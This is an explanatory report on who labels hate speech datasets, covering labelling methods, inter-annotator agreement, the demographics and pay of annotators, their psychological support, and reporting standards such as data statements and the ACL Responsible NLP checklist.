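# Who labels offensive content: the demographics, pay and psychological support of annotators in hate speech research

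## How hateful text is labelled, and who does the work

Hate speech detection is the use of software to find text that attacks people for belonging to a group, such as Muslims, women or Black people. Social media companies use it to remove posts or queue them for human review, and social scientists use it to measure how much abuse circulates online. Nearly every such system learns from a hate speech dataset, which is a collection of texts, very often from Twitter, that people called annotators have read and labelled, for example as "hateful" or "not hateful". The system learns to reproduce the annotators' judgements, so it matters who they were and how they worked.

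The term "hate speech dataset" is imprecise. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys 135 such datasets in 36 languages, including collections of abusive and offensive language and some on harassment and cyberbullying.

### From a post to a training label

Suppose someone writes on a social network: "Another immigrant family on our street. There goes the neighbourhood." A research team that wants to study hostility to immigrants first has to find posts like this. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, put abuse at probably less than 1% of what people post, so annotators given a random sample would read mostly harmless messages. Many teams instead search for keywords, such as "immigrant", which would find this post. Wang and colleagues counted keyword search in 73 of their 135 datasets. Other teams collect from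 pages or accounts where they expect hate. These methods greatly increase the share of abusive posts, which averaged 36.7% of the content in the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed.

The team also chooses the labels annotators can use. The simplest scheme has two, but many teams use a tree of labels, in which annotators first decide whether a post is hateful and then what kind of hate it contains or whom it attacks. Written guidelines define hate speech, sometimes with examples and rulings on hard cases such as irony. Several annotators then read each post, usually without the conversation around it.

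Suppose three annotators read the post about the neighbourhood. The first takes it as a claim that immigrants ruin an area and labels it hateful. The second hesitates because the post contains no slur, but also labels it hateful. The third thinks the writer is mocking neighbours who talk like that and labels it not hateful. Under a majority vote, the post enters the dataset as hateful. Unless the team publishes the individual labels, later users of the dataset won't know that one of the three annotators disagreed.

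Majority vote is the most common way to settle such a split; Wang and colleagues found it in 48 datasets. In 27 others the researchers brought in extra annotators, and in eight they held meetings to discuss the disagreements. For nine datasets, researchers discarded the posts on which annotators disagreed, which removes the ambiguous cases that a detection system will meet in use. Researchers can also keep the proportion of annotators who chose each label. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) gives the example of Perspective, Google's commercial toxicity classifier, which is trained on the share of annotators who called a text toxic. The invented post would score about 0.67.

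Inter-annotator agreement measures how often annotators give the same text the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of annotator pairs who gave a post the same label. The three readers above form three pairs, and only one pair matches, so agreement on that post is 33%. Raw percentages can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. Two annotators who each labelled nine posts in ten "not hateful" at random would still agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report a statistic called kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts.

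### One definition or many opinions

Whether low agreement between annotators is a fault depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims that earlier researchers had mostly left mixed. In prescriptive annotation, the dataset's creators write one definition into the guidelines and ask annotators to apply it regardless of their own views. A platform that wants software to enforce its content policy needs labels of this kind, and disagreement then means that an annotator made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap. In descriptive annotation, the creators ask for each annotator's own judgement and keep the differences. If two annotators label a post hateful and a third labels it "not hateful", the third label is a finding that a majority vote would erase.

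To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had 60 workers label the same 200 tweets, in three groups of 20:

| What the group received | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines, and a request to set personal feelings aside | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition of hate speech, and the question whether the post met it | 72.5% | 0.15 |

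The last row shows, surprisingly, that workers given a short definition agreed no better than workers who gave their own opinions. Only the group with detailed guidelines agreed more closely. The researchers also asked only that group to set personal feelings aside, so the guidelines may not account for the whole difference. They deliberately picked tweets that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary posts.

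The two aims lead to different views of whether an annotator's identity matters. Bhandari argues that a precise rulebook leaves so little to personal judgement that people with no experience of the abuse can apply it, whereas a descriptive dataset may need a diverse group of annotators or members of the group under attack. Röttger and colleagues recommend diverse annotators under prescriptive rules too, because no guidelines cover every post and biases can persist even where the guidance is explicit. Their position is safer. High agreement shows that annotators applied a rule in the same way, but people with a shared blind spot would also agree with one another. The rule also reflects its writer's view of what counts as hateful, and that view affects every label.

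In practice it is often hard to tell which aim a team had. Bhandari classified 18 of 22 datasets as prescriptive. One of the 18 was ConvAbuse, a 2021 dataset of abuse in conversations with chatbots, which Röttger and colleagues had classified as descriptive. If specialists draw opposite conclusions from the paper that introduced a dataset, later users can hardly know whether the labels were meant to reflect the annotators' own views.

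### Where the annotators come from

Vidgen and Derczynski found that experts or trained workers had labelled 28 of the 63 datasets they reviewed, crowd workers 21, and a mixture of the two another seven. These categories describe skill more than employment. Grouping annotators by who recruits them is more useful for understanding what anyone can find out about them. The recruiter may be a crowdsourcing platform, a research team that hires a few people, a university group that uses its own students or the authors themselves, or an outsourcing firm.

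Crowdsourcing means hiring many workers through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, usually for payment by the task. Researchers can restrict a task to certain countries or to workers with a good record, but they have to ask the workers for any other details. Röttger and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk for their experiment and published a data statement, a structured description of a dataset that includes the people who labelled it. The workers were adults based in the UK, and half reported being men and half women. The team collected no other demographic details. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) warn in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* that it may also be harder to keep in regular contact with workers hired through a third party.

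Researchers can get to know a small hired team much more easily. They choose its members, can train them and meet them to discuss difficult posts, and can ask which dialects they speak or whether they have been targets of abuse. Readers of the dataset paper depend on what the researchers report, which may be only the word "expert". Vidgen and Derczynski complain that this word can refer to a language-technology specialist, an undergraduate with modest training, a member of the attacked group or a researcher with a doctorate in the study of prejudice.

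Students and authors who annotate are even closer to the project, and the same reporting problem applies to them. Vidgen and Derczynski suspect, though they give no measurements, that those who work in language technology may unintentionally label subtle or humorous abuse as harmless because they expect software to miss it.

Outsourcing firms employ annotators and sell the labelling as a service. From November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to a firm in Kenya, according to the TIME magazine investigation quoted in FlowingData's *Manual removal of harmful text to train AI models* (2023). OpenAI wanted labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train a detector that would be built into ChatGPT. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, the reporter behind the investigation names the firm as Sama and describes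 employees who read snippets and sorted them by type of toxicity. Outsiders seldom see such firms' staff records. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) note in *Locating Risk* that commercial annotation services publish little about how they warn workers of disturbing content, and that secrecy in the technology industry makes its treatment of contracted workers hard to study.

### Two early datasets

Researchers took different approaches to labelling two of the datasets that dominated the field by 2020, but readers might learn little about the annotators in either case.

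Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, labelled 16,914 tweets themselves: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and the rest as neither. Their 11 criteria, partly derived from an essay on white privilege, included using a slur, negatively stereotyping a minority and defending xenophobia. To reduce their own bias, they asked an outsider to review the labels. They describe her as a gender studies student, aged 25, who was a feminist but not an activist. Kappa for her agreement with their labels was 0.84. Because she was reviewing existing labels, that figure may overstate how closely two people labelling independently would agree.

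Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements, and when the reviewer changed a label, she nearly always changed it to "neither". One tweet called some lemon tarts horrible, under the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted a lot of sexist abuse. The authors had labelled the tweet sexist, but the reviewer disagreed.

The paper briefly describes the reviewer but gives only the names and university of the two people who did the original labelling. Gaps like this make mistakes more likely. Vidgen and Derczynski later wrote that self-identified anti-racist activists and feminists had labelled the dataset, which does not match the 2016 paper. They may have been thinking of another paper Waseem published that year, whose annotators were feminist activists and crowd workers, according to Röttger and colleagues.

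For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of words that internet users had identified as hate speech, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets. Crowd workers on the platform CrowdFlower labelled each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hate speech, or as neither. They had a definition, a paragraph of explanation and a reminder that an offensive word alone does not make a tweet hateful. At least three workers labelled each tweet and the majority decided, which left 24,802 tweets with a label.

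A majority of workers chose "hate speech" for only 5% of the tweets, and the choice was unanimous for just 1.3%. At least one worker therefore disagreed on roughly three out of four tweets labelled hate speech in the dataset. CrowdFlower reported an agreement score of 92%, but by the researchers' own figures all the workers agreed on only about two thirds of the tweets, so the score must measure something looser than unanimity.

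Davidson and colleagues noticed that workers tended to label racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. They concluded that such classifications reflect "our own subjective biases". The researchers did not report how many workers took part, where they lived, what languages they spoke or what they earned, so it is impossible to say whose biases these were. Röttger and colleagues judged that neither this dataset nor Waseem and Hovy's clearly fits the prescriptive or the descriptive model.

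### Annotators and content moderators

Annotators do a different job from content moderators. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* defines moderators as workers who review what users post against a platform's policies and act on violations. An annotator's label is used to train software and has no effect on the post itself. The two jobs do overlap. Sama moderated content for Facebook before it labelled text for OpenAI, and professional moderators supplied the labels for three of the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed.

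Research on how this work affects people has concentrated on moderators. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports no known study of how frequent exposure to hate speech affects annotators, and refers readers to an article on moderators. In *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024) still found that less was known about annotators than about moderators. They believe that annotation does more harm than moderation because it requires closer reading. This remains a conjecture because they lacked the ethics approval to interview annotators in depth and worked from existing literature.

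Studies of content moderators offer indirect evidence about annotators because the two groups see some of the same material. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, 76.9% of the moderators surveyed reported exposure to hate speech. But 34.4% also reported exposure to child sexual abuse material, whereas annotators of hate speech datasets have mostly read text. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) treats moderation and data labelling as branches of one kind of "content work". *I've Seen Enough* (2025) instead puts data labellers in its comparison group, among technology workers who did not expect large volumes of graphic content every day. Findings about moderators can therefore suggest which harms to look for in annotators, but they cannot show how common those harms are.

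The rest of this report covers who hate speech annotators are, which languages and dialects they know, how much of this information dataset papers report and why so much is missing. It also covers how much, if at all, an annotator's identity changes the labels, what annotators earn, how reading hateful text affects them and what support they get.

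## What dataset papers report about their annotators

Most hate speech datasets come with little information about the people who labelled them. Four reviews have counted these omissions. Each used its own sample and its own test of what counts as information, so comparing their results takes some care.

The earliest count, by Vidgen and Derczynski, covers 63 datasets from 2016 to 2020. For 27 of them, the creators gave no information about the annotators' identity. For 24, they gave very little, such as whether the annotators were native speakers of the language. They described the annotators in detail for only 12, just four of which were in English, although English has more datasets than any other language.

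For each of 135 datasets, Wang and colleagues recorded which personal details the creators had reported about their annotators. Their main source was an online catalogue that Vidgen and Derczynski had started, and they added newer datasets from Google Scholar searches that ended in February 2025.

*HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) compares national laws, platform rules and research datasets on hate speech. The research part covers 38 dataset papers in 20 languages, dated 2017 to 2023, with only one from 2023. The team favoured highly cited papers, but took most or all of the available datasets for languages that have few. Researchers then answered 34 questions about each paper, nine of them about annotators. They checked whether the paper mentioned payment or a reward, whether it gave the annotators' age, gender, religion, race, education and language proficiency, whether the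 annotators were representative of the target groups, and whether the authors covered therapy for them. *HATEPRISM* itself contains results for only four of these questions: payment, religion, race and language.

The last review, *Toxic language detection* (Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni, 2023), covers only Arabic. It examined 54 datasets, each described in at least one paper. Its definition of toxic language is broad enough to include some datasets on misinformation and adult content. Its 18 criteria included whether annotators received financial and emotional support.

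| What the creators reported | Wang and colleagues (135 datasets) | Rizwan and colleagues (38 papers) | Bensalem and colleagues (54 Arabic works) | Vidgen and Derczynski (63 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who the annotators were | 78 (58%) | – | – | 27 (43%) |
| Age | 33 (24%) | – | – | – |
| Gender | 33 (24%) | – | – | – |
| Language | 32 (24%) | 22 (58%) | – | – |
| Education | 27 (20%) | – | – | – |
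| Location or nationality | 18 (13%) | – | – | – |
| Race or ethnicity | 16 (12%) | 6 (16%) | – | – |
| Profession, income or similar | 10 (7%) | – | – | – |
| Experience of the subject, social media or online abuse | 7 (5%) | – | – | – |
| Sexual orientation | 6 (4%) | – | – | – |
| Political leaning | 3 (2%) | – | – | – |
| Religion | – | 1 (3%) | – | – |
| Pay | 8 papers | 8 (21%) | 5 (9%) | – |
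| Wellbeing or emotional support | 9 papers | – | 2 (4%) | – |
| Ethics approval or exemption | 14 papers | – | – | – |

A dash means that the review contains no count. Wang and colleagues counted personal details by dataset, but pay, wellbeing and ethics by paper. Some papers introduce several datasets, so there are fewer than 135 papers, and the counts by paper should not be converted to percentages of 135. The eight papers counted under pay discussed recruitment, mostly in relation to compensation. Rizwan and colleagues published percentages, and the counts in their column are calculated from these.

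The education figure in the table is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give 18 datasets in their text and 27 in their table. Their table names 22 papers under education, so 27 is more likely to be right.

### Personal details

The 57 datasets with some demographic information about their annotators included about three details each on average, mostly age, gender, language and education. Only 16 of them included race or ethnicity.

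The omissions matter most when they concern whether annotators belong to the groups under attack. Vidgen and Derczynski suggested that dataset creators record annotators' age, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, research field and years of experience, and whether they had seen or suffered online abuse. They thought the choice should depend on the subject. Anyone who publishes a dataset on Islamophobia, for example, should at least report the annotators' religion.

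Few dataset papers report their annotators' religion or sexual orientation. Rizwan and colleagues found that only one of 38 papers reported religion, although their sample included a well-known dataset of religious hatred in Arabic tweets. Wang and colleagues found sexual orientation reported for six of 135 datasets and published no count for religion. Readers can rarely learn from a paper whether any Muslims helped to label anti-Muslim posts, or whether any gay people labelled homophobic ones.

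Vidgen and Derczynski found no dataset with systematic information on whether annotators had been targets of abuse or had seen it online. Five years later, Wang and colleagues counted seven datasets with some information about annotators' prior experience, a wider category that also includes familiarity with social media or the subject matter.

Even a basic detail such as the annotators' location can be useful. Vidgen and Derczynski pointed out that the annotators of a large 2018 dataset had labelled English posts while working in Venezuela, where most people do not speak English, and thought this might have introduced biases. Readers cannot raise the same concern about a paper that omits the annotators' location, so creators who disclose more also expose themselves to more criticism.

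Some dataset papers omit information more basic than demographics. For 23 of the 135 datasets, Wang and colleagues could not establish how many annotators had labelled each text. Vidgen and Derczynski found that 27 of the 63 datasets they examined had no published annotation guidelines, and another 20 had only a short summary. Without the guidelines, readers can't tell how much was left to the annotators' own judgement, even if they know who the annotators were.

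Researchers who want to test whether annotators' identity affects their labels also need each annotator's individual labels, linked to that person's details. Bensalem and colleagues found individual labels in only six of the 54 Arabic datasets. One of the six is a misogyny dataset whose annotators were chosen for their different genders and beliefs, to study how they disagreed. The other 48 can't be used for this kind of test, even if their annotators are described.

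### Pay, wellbeing and ethics review

The table's counts for pay are low in every review, and they may still overstate how many papers let a reader check whether annotators earned a fair hourly rate. Rizwan and colleagues counted any paper that mentioned payment or a reward, even if it gave no amount, and found eight out of 38. Five of the 54 Arabic works explicitly mentioned payment, and only some of those five included the wage.

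The Arabic papers reported how consistently annotators had worked, a measure of label quality, far more often than whether they had been paid. Bensalem and colleagues found only 15 works with no information about inter-annotator agreement.

Bensalem and colleagues applied a lenient standard for emotional support, and only two works met it. The first, which presented a dataset of YouTube videos containing religious hatred, reported warning annotators that the content was harmful and letting them stop at any time. The second, which presented a multilingual set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, reported following published guidelines on protecting annotators' wellbeing. Only the YouTube paper mentioned both pay and support.

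Rizwan and colleagues set a much higher standard by asking about therapy, which most of the measures researchers describe would not meet. Wang and colleagues found nine papers that discussed the wellbeing of annotators, other participants or the researchers. In some cases annotators could leave at any time, as with the YouTube dataset. Other teams held briefing sessions and regular check-ins, or offered mental health support. None of the reviewers tried to find out how many annotators used such support or whether it helped.

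Researchers wrote more often about the people whose posts they had collected. Wang and colleagues found 21 papers that discussed anonymisation, more than twice as many as discussed wellbeing, and 11 that considered how someone might misuse the dataset. Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply after the data is released, and annotators face their main risk earlier, while reading it.

Only 14 papers mentioned approval or an exemption from an ethics committee, and another 27 discussed ethics without disclosing whether a committee had reviewed the project. Ethics review could fill some of the gap, because a university committee may ask about pay and distress even if the paper never reports the answers. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the more recent papers address ethics at least in part.

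### How far the counts can be trusted

Researchers may have acted responsibly without reporting it. In the Arabic review, Bensalem and colleagues found pay mentioned in five works, only three of which were among the 13 they classed as crowdsourced. Since crowd workers normally work for money, most of the other ten teams probably paid their annotators but didn't report it. The reviewers recognised this and counted only explicit disclosures. Wang and colleagues also caution that authors who omit ethics from a paper may still have gone through a review and behaved ethically.

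Their figure of 54 also includes a few datasets labelled by software and others made by merging or converting existing labels, so those papers had few or no new annotators to describe. Leaving them out would raise the Arabic percentages only slightly. If nine works dropped out, for instance, five mentions of pay would be 11% instead of 9%.

Information about annotators may also be available outside the paper. Vidgen and Derczynski cited a 2017 dataset of Wikipedia comments as an example of detailed annotator information, and described how other researchers had used its records to study the effect of annotators' demographics. Wang and colleagues listed the same dataset among the 78 with no demographics, perhaps because they relied on the paper and the details were in the data files. Their list also includes Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which is more a matter of judgement, since Waseem and Hovy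 described their outside reviewer but not themselves.

The reviewers' judgements differ more widely on language. Rizwan and colleagues reported that 58% of papers specified the annotators' language proficiency, while Wang and colleagues found language information for 24% of datasets. Different samples do not fully explain the gap. The two reviews have 25 papers in common, and Wang and colleagues found language information for only four of these. Rizwan and colleagues had 13 other papers. Even if all 13 specified language, the total would be 17, but they reported 22. The two teams must therefore have judged at least five of the shared papers differently.

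It isn't clear which team was right. One may have accepted a passing mention of native speakers that the other ignored. All the percentages in the table are best treated as approximate, including those that only one team counted.

About two thirds of the papers in Rizwan and colleagues' sample also appear in Wang and colleagues' review, and both teams drew on Vidgen and Derczynski's work to select datasets. All four studies find poor reporting, but their findings are not independent because they are based partly on the same papers.

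All four teams also worked mainly or entirely with datasets available to other researchers. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the reviews about datasets that companies commission for their own use, such as the labelled text that OpenAI bought from Sama. Those datasets usually have no accompanying paper that could describe the annotators.

### Whether reporting has improved

Vidgen and Derczynski found no information about annotators for 43% of datasets in 2020, and Wang and colleagues found no demographics for 58% in 2025. These figures don't establish that reporting got worse, because the reviews used different measures and the later sample contains many of the earlier datasets. Vidgen and Derczynski considered expertise as well as demographics, so a paper that described its annotators only as trained researchers might have stayed out of their lowest category and still counted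 as reporting no demographics in Wang and colleagues' review.

Sorting Wang and colleagues' own list by year is a better test because it keeps the measure the same. About three in ten of the papers published up to 2020 reported at least one of the personal details covered in their table, compared with about six in ten of those published from 2021 onwards. Reporting has therefore probably improved a good deal, and the low overall figure is due in large part to older datasets. The missing details are hard to add years later, so the gap also affects detection systems trained on those datasets.

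The improvement may be smaller than it appears. A paper counted as reporting on its annotators if it gave a single detail, and a sentence such as "the annotators were native speakers" omits most of what a reader would want to know. The newest papers also came from the first three pages of search results, which may favour prominent work by teams with more time and money to document it. The searches ended in early 2025, so the trend since then is unknown.

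### What fuller reporting looks like

The creators of a 2021 dataset of English-language hate expressed with emoji published much more than most. Their data statement covers the eleven people who worked on the training examples, ten of whom they hired as annotators for three weeks and one as an expert to check quality. The annotators wrote the examples as well as labelling them. The statement and the accompanying note on harm answer most of the nine questions that Rizwan and colleagues asked:

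| Question | What the creators of the emoji dataset disclosed |
|---|---|
| Pay | £16 an hour, and £20 for the expert |
| Age | Eight people aged 18–29 and three aged 30–39 |
| Gender | Six women and five men |
| Religion | Four Muslims; the others atheist or without a religious affiliation |
| Race or ethnicity | Seven white; the others from backgrounds including Turkish, Middle Eastern, and mixed white and South Asian |
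| Education | Three with a high school education, one with an undergraduate degree, four with a taught graduate degree and three with a research degree |
| Language | Nine native English speakers and two fluent non-native speakers |
| Match with the target groups | No direct statement |
| Therapy | Mental health support, briefings and regular check-ins, but no specific mention of therapy |

The creators added details Rizwan and colleagues did not ask about. Seven of the eleven people were British, and the others were Jordanian, Irish, Polish and Spanish. Nine used emoji and social media more than once a day, which is relevant to a dataset about emoji. Ten had seen other people suffer abuse online, and seven had been targets themselves. Vidgen and Derczynski had looked for figures like these last two a year earlier, without success.

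These details take up roughly a page of an appendix, so length is not a major obstacle for a team of this size. A project with hundreds of crowd workers would have to collect them by questionnaire but could summarise them in the same way.

The annotators' instructions named trans, gay and disabled people among the groups to write about, but the statement includes nothing about the annotators' sexual orientation or disabilities, or about whether any of them were trans. Readers can therefore tell that Muslims helped label anti-Muslim examples, but not whether trans, gay or disabled people helped label the examples targeting them.

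The same researchers wrote emoji test cases to find weaknesses in existing detectors, and a separate team of three annotators labelled them. All three were women in their thirties, from Argentina, Britain and Iraq, and their listed ethnicities were white and Arab. No Black annotator checked the labels on the 582 cases about Black people. Most dataset papers do not report enough about their annotators for a reader to notice such a gap.

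## Why the details are left out, and what reporting standards ask for

Researchers have had detailed advice on describing annotators since 2018, so a lack of guidance is a poor explanation for the gaps in recent dataset papers. But three of the four main standards are voluntary, and authors who must follow the fourth can decline to describe their annotators and still publish.

### What the four standards cover

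*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed the data statement because developers often use data from one population to build technology for another. A data statement should give personal details of the people who produced the text, the people who annotated it, and anyone who wrote the annotation guidelines. The latest version appears in Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024).

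*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts an idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. Its questions about a dataset range from funding to maintenance, and only a few concern annotators. A team could answer every question without reporting its annotators' ages, religions or languages.

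In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) wrote questions specifically for crowdsourced annotation. They illustrated possible answers with a hypothetical project in which annotators rate 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The project team recruits people who have experienced online harassment, warns them that the tweets may revive past trauma, and publishes a demographic breakdown of the annotators.

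The fourth standard is the Responsible NLP (natural language processing) checklist of ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Five of its questions concern annotators and other human participants.

| Subject | Data statements (2018 version) | Datasheets | CrowdWorkSheets | Responsible NLP checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
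| Personal details | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status | – | Totals for the whole pool, if the creators have them | Basic demographic and geographic characteristics |
| Training and recruitment | Training in linguistics or another relevant field | Type of worker, such as students or crowd workers | Platform, reasons for choosing it, any selection by demographics | Method of recruitment |
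| Pay | – | Amount | Amount, and any pay standard considered | Amount, and whether it is adequate for people in the annotators' situation |
| Instructions and risks | – | – | Exact instructions, risks and advance warnings | Full instructions, including any warnings |
| Consent | – | Only that of people the data describes | Whether annotators knew how the team would release the data, and whether they can withdraw theirs | Whether and how people consented to the use of their data |
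| Ethics review | – | Any review and its outcome | – | Approval or exemption |
| Match with affected communities | – | – | Whether the pool includes them | – |

A dash means that the standard has no specific question on the subject.

Only the checklist is compulsory, and only for papers submitted through ACL Rolling Review. Davidson and colleagues, for example, published their dataset at a social media conference outside that system. The checklist's guidance recommends using data statements and datasheets to help document data.

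Authors complete the checklist as part of the submission form. They must name the section of the paper that contains the information for each "yes" answer, and either explain each "no" or supply what is missing. According to the instructions, a "no" is "not grounds for rejection". Editors can, however, reject a paper without review if its authors systematically fail to provide sections or explanations, or fill in the checklist misleadingly.

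Readers can now see the answers too. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that it would publish the completed checklist with every accepted paper, starting with that year's EMNLP, a major conference in the field.

The wording of the demographics question may cause some omissions. The question is about the annotators, but the guidance beneath it recommends a data statement describing the "author population", which suggests the people who wrote the texts. A hurried researcher could answer "yes" after describing only the Twitter users in a dataset.

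ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* advise reviewers that annotation of potentially traumatising material, including hate speech, may justify an in-depth ethics review. Such a review would examine whether the team had adequate safeguards.

### How authors fill in the checklist

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025. The 1,809 main-programme papers among them had 2,074 "no" answers that needed a justification. Authors left 213 of these justifications blank and wrote ten words or fewer for another 721, together about 45% of the total.

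Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word count is a crude measure. A ten-word answer such as "The annotators were the authors, who received no extra pay" would count as inadequate, although readers learn a good deal from it. The blank answers are harder to excuse. Every paper in the sample had passed peer review, so evidently neither reviewers nor editors had insisted on an explanation.

In 77 main-programme papers, authors also contradicted themselves, answering that they had used no annotators or other human participants and then answering "yes" to a more specific question about them. The checklist's section on annotators had far fewer "yes" answers than the rest, but many papers involve no annotators, so this does not show how many authors withheld details.

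Authors may also answer "yes" on a checklist without reporting the information in their paper. *ConfReady* (2025), which presents software to help authors with checklists, cites earlier evidence that authors' answers do not always match their papers. Jinnath and Zhao did not check whether the sections that authors cited contained that information.

For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 ACL papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set, the model's output matched the researchers' final labels about as closely as two researchers' independent labels matched each other. For each task, the team calculated the share of applicable details that the paper reported.

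That share rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, modestly in 2022, the checklist's first year, and more slowly afterwards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist brought a substantial immediate improvement, and suggest that it may have formalised habits that were already spreading. They cannot tell what authors would have done without it. Reporting also improved from 2021 onwards in Wang and colleagues' list of hate speech datasets, which is too early for the checklist to have started the trend.

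Papers mostly report practical details. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported the recruitment method for 90% of tasks and the annotators' level of expertise for 87%, but language proficiency for only 24% and training for 19%. Papers on socially sensitive subjects, including hate speech, did not systematically report more than others. These rates may be too high, because the team selected papers that mentioned annotation in the title or abstract.

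### Why authors might leave details out

Neither research team asked authors why they had omitted details. Jinnath and Zhao had a large collection of written justifications, which probably contain some answers, but they sorted them by length, not by reason. The explanations are therefore inferences, and some have much better support than others.

Many teams probably never had these details about their annotators. Wong (2024), in *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?*, reviewed 48 hate speech detection systems, about a third of which relied on anonymous crowdsourcing platforms. Röttger and colleagues stated that they had collected little beyond their crowd workers' gender and location. Díaz and colleagues seem to expect such gaps, since their question about demographics begins "If you have any". But a lack of information cannot explain why researchers who do the labelling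 themselves leave out their own backgrounds, as Waseem and Hovy did.

Crowdsourcing platforms may make the details hard or expensive to obtain. Díaz and colleagues note that some platforms give researchers more freedom than others to choose a particular group of workers. Extra charges for this could deter a small team, although we can only guess how often they do. Researchers can also ask the workers themselves. One team published details such as race, gender and political affiliation for the pool of 1,481 annotators behind its 2018 sentiment dataset, so disclosure is possible even with a very large pool.

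Page limits are a weak reason for omitting details about annotators, at least at ACL conferences, where authors can put them in supplementary material and the published checklist does not count towards the limit. Stating that annotators were native speakers takes only a few words, yet Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that language proficiency was not reported for three quarters of tasks. Space may have been a better reason at other venues or in earlier years.

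Ethics review may indirectly contribute to the lack of detail about annotators. In the United States, the federal rules define a human subject as someone *about whom* a researcher obtains information. An annotator who labels a tweet gives information about the tweet, so an ethics board may decide that the project needs no review. Shmueli and colleagues argued in 2021 that the rules were not written with crowdsourcing platforms in mind, and they identified ways language research can harm crowd workers. If researchers also ask about an annotator's religion or experience of abuse, they are collecting information about the annotator, and an exemption is harder to justify. This gives researchers a reason not to ask, but whether any have acted on it is conjecture.

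Some researchers regard labelling as ordinary work. *They Are Not the Same* (2026), which introduces emotion labels for recorded conversations, describes its annotation as "part of normal research activity". Wong found that the creators of hate speech systems had rarely obtained ethics approval, though that finding depends on what they chose to publish. Without an ethics review, researchers have one less occasion to write down the pay, risks and consent procedure, but they can still publish them.

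Privacy law gives researchers good reason to be cautious about collecting some details. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on a person's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or, in some cases, scientific research with suitable safeguards. European researchers can therefore ask annotators for these details, but they have to justify collecting them and protect the answers.

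Article 9 is probably not the main reason for omissions, because most dataset papers also leave out age, gender and education, which it does not cover. Wang and colleagues found that race and sexual orientation are reported even less often, so the law may have discouraged some disclosure of sensitive details, although authors may also have considered those details less relevant. The law also does not explain why pay rates are missing.

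Privacy is a stated reason in at least one case. The team that created the emotion labels added no demographic attributes to its released files, to reduce data-protection risks. It did not specify whether it meant the speakers' attributes or the annotators'.

A related worry is that people who spread hatred of Muslims or gay people might harass someone who labelled their posts, especially if the dataset also revealed that the annotator belonged to the targeted group. This is plausible, but evidence is lacking that it has led authors to withhold details. The risk would justify withholding annotators' names, and perhaps all sensitive details when the annotators are two named authors, but it is a much weaker reason to omit the average age of 300 crowd workers.

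Researchers may also think trained annotators are interchangeable. Díaz and colleagues trace this idea to factory piecework and argue that many crowdsourcing platforms are built around it. It also fits prescriptive annotation, in which all annotators are supposed to apply the same rule. Papers describe annotators' expertise far more often than their language or background, which is consistent with this belief. But the belief should matter less for subjective topics, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting on those was not generally fuller. Authors may instead be following the example of earlier papers.

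The evidence for weak incentives is stronger. ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor among several, and papers have been accepted with justifications left blank. Disclosure also invites criticism. ACL Rolling Review acknowledges a similar fear in its guidance, that reviewers might use complete honesty about a paper's limitations as a reason to reject it, and promises to instruct them not to.

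Weak incentives and a failure to collect the details are probably the most important reasons, and they reinforce each other. A team that expects no questions about its annotators has little reason to ask them anything before the work begins, and may be unable to contact them afterwards. Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the submission form reject empty justifications. This would be easy to implement, but the form would still accept "we did not collect this information".

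### Separate totals and linked records

The privacy problem depends heavily on how a team publishes the details. Suppose eleven annotators each answer five yes-or-no questions about whether they are Muslim, gay, disabled, a non-native speaker or a past target of online abuse. The team could publish linked records, with one row per person showing all five answers, or separate totals, such as three Muslims and two gay people.

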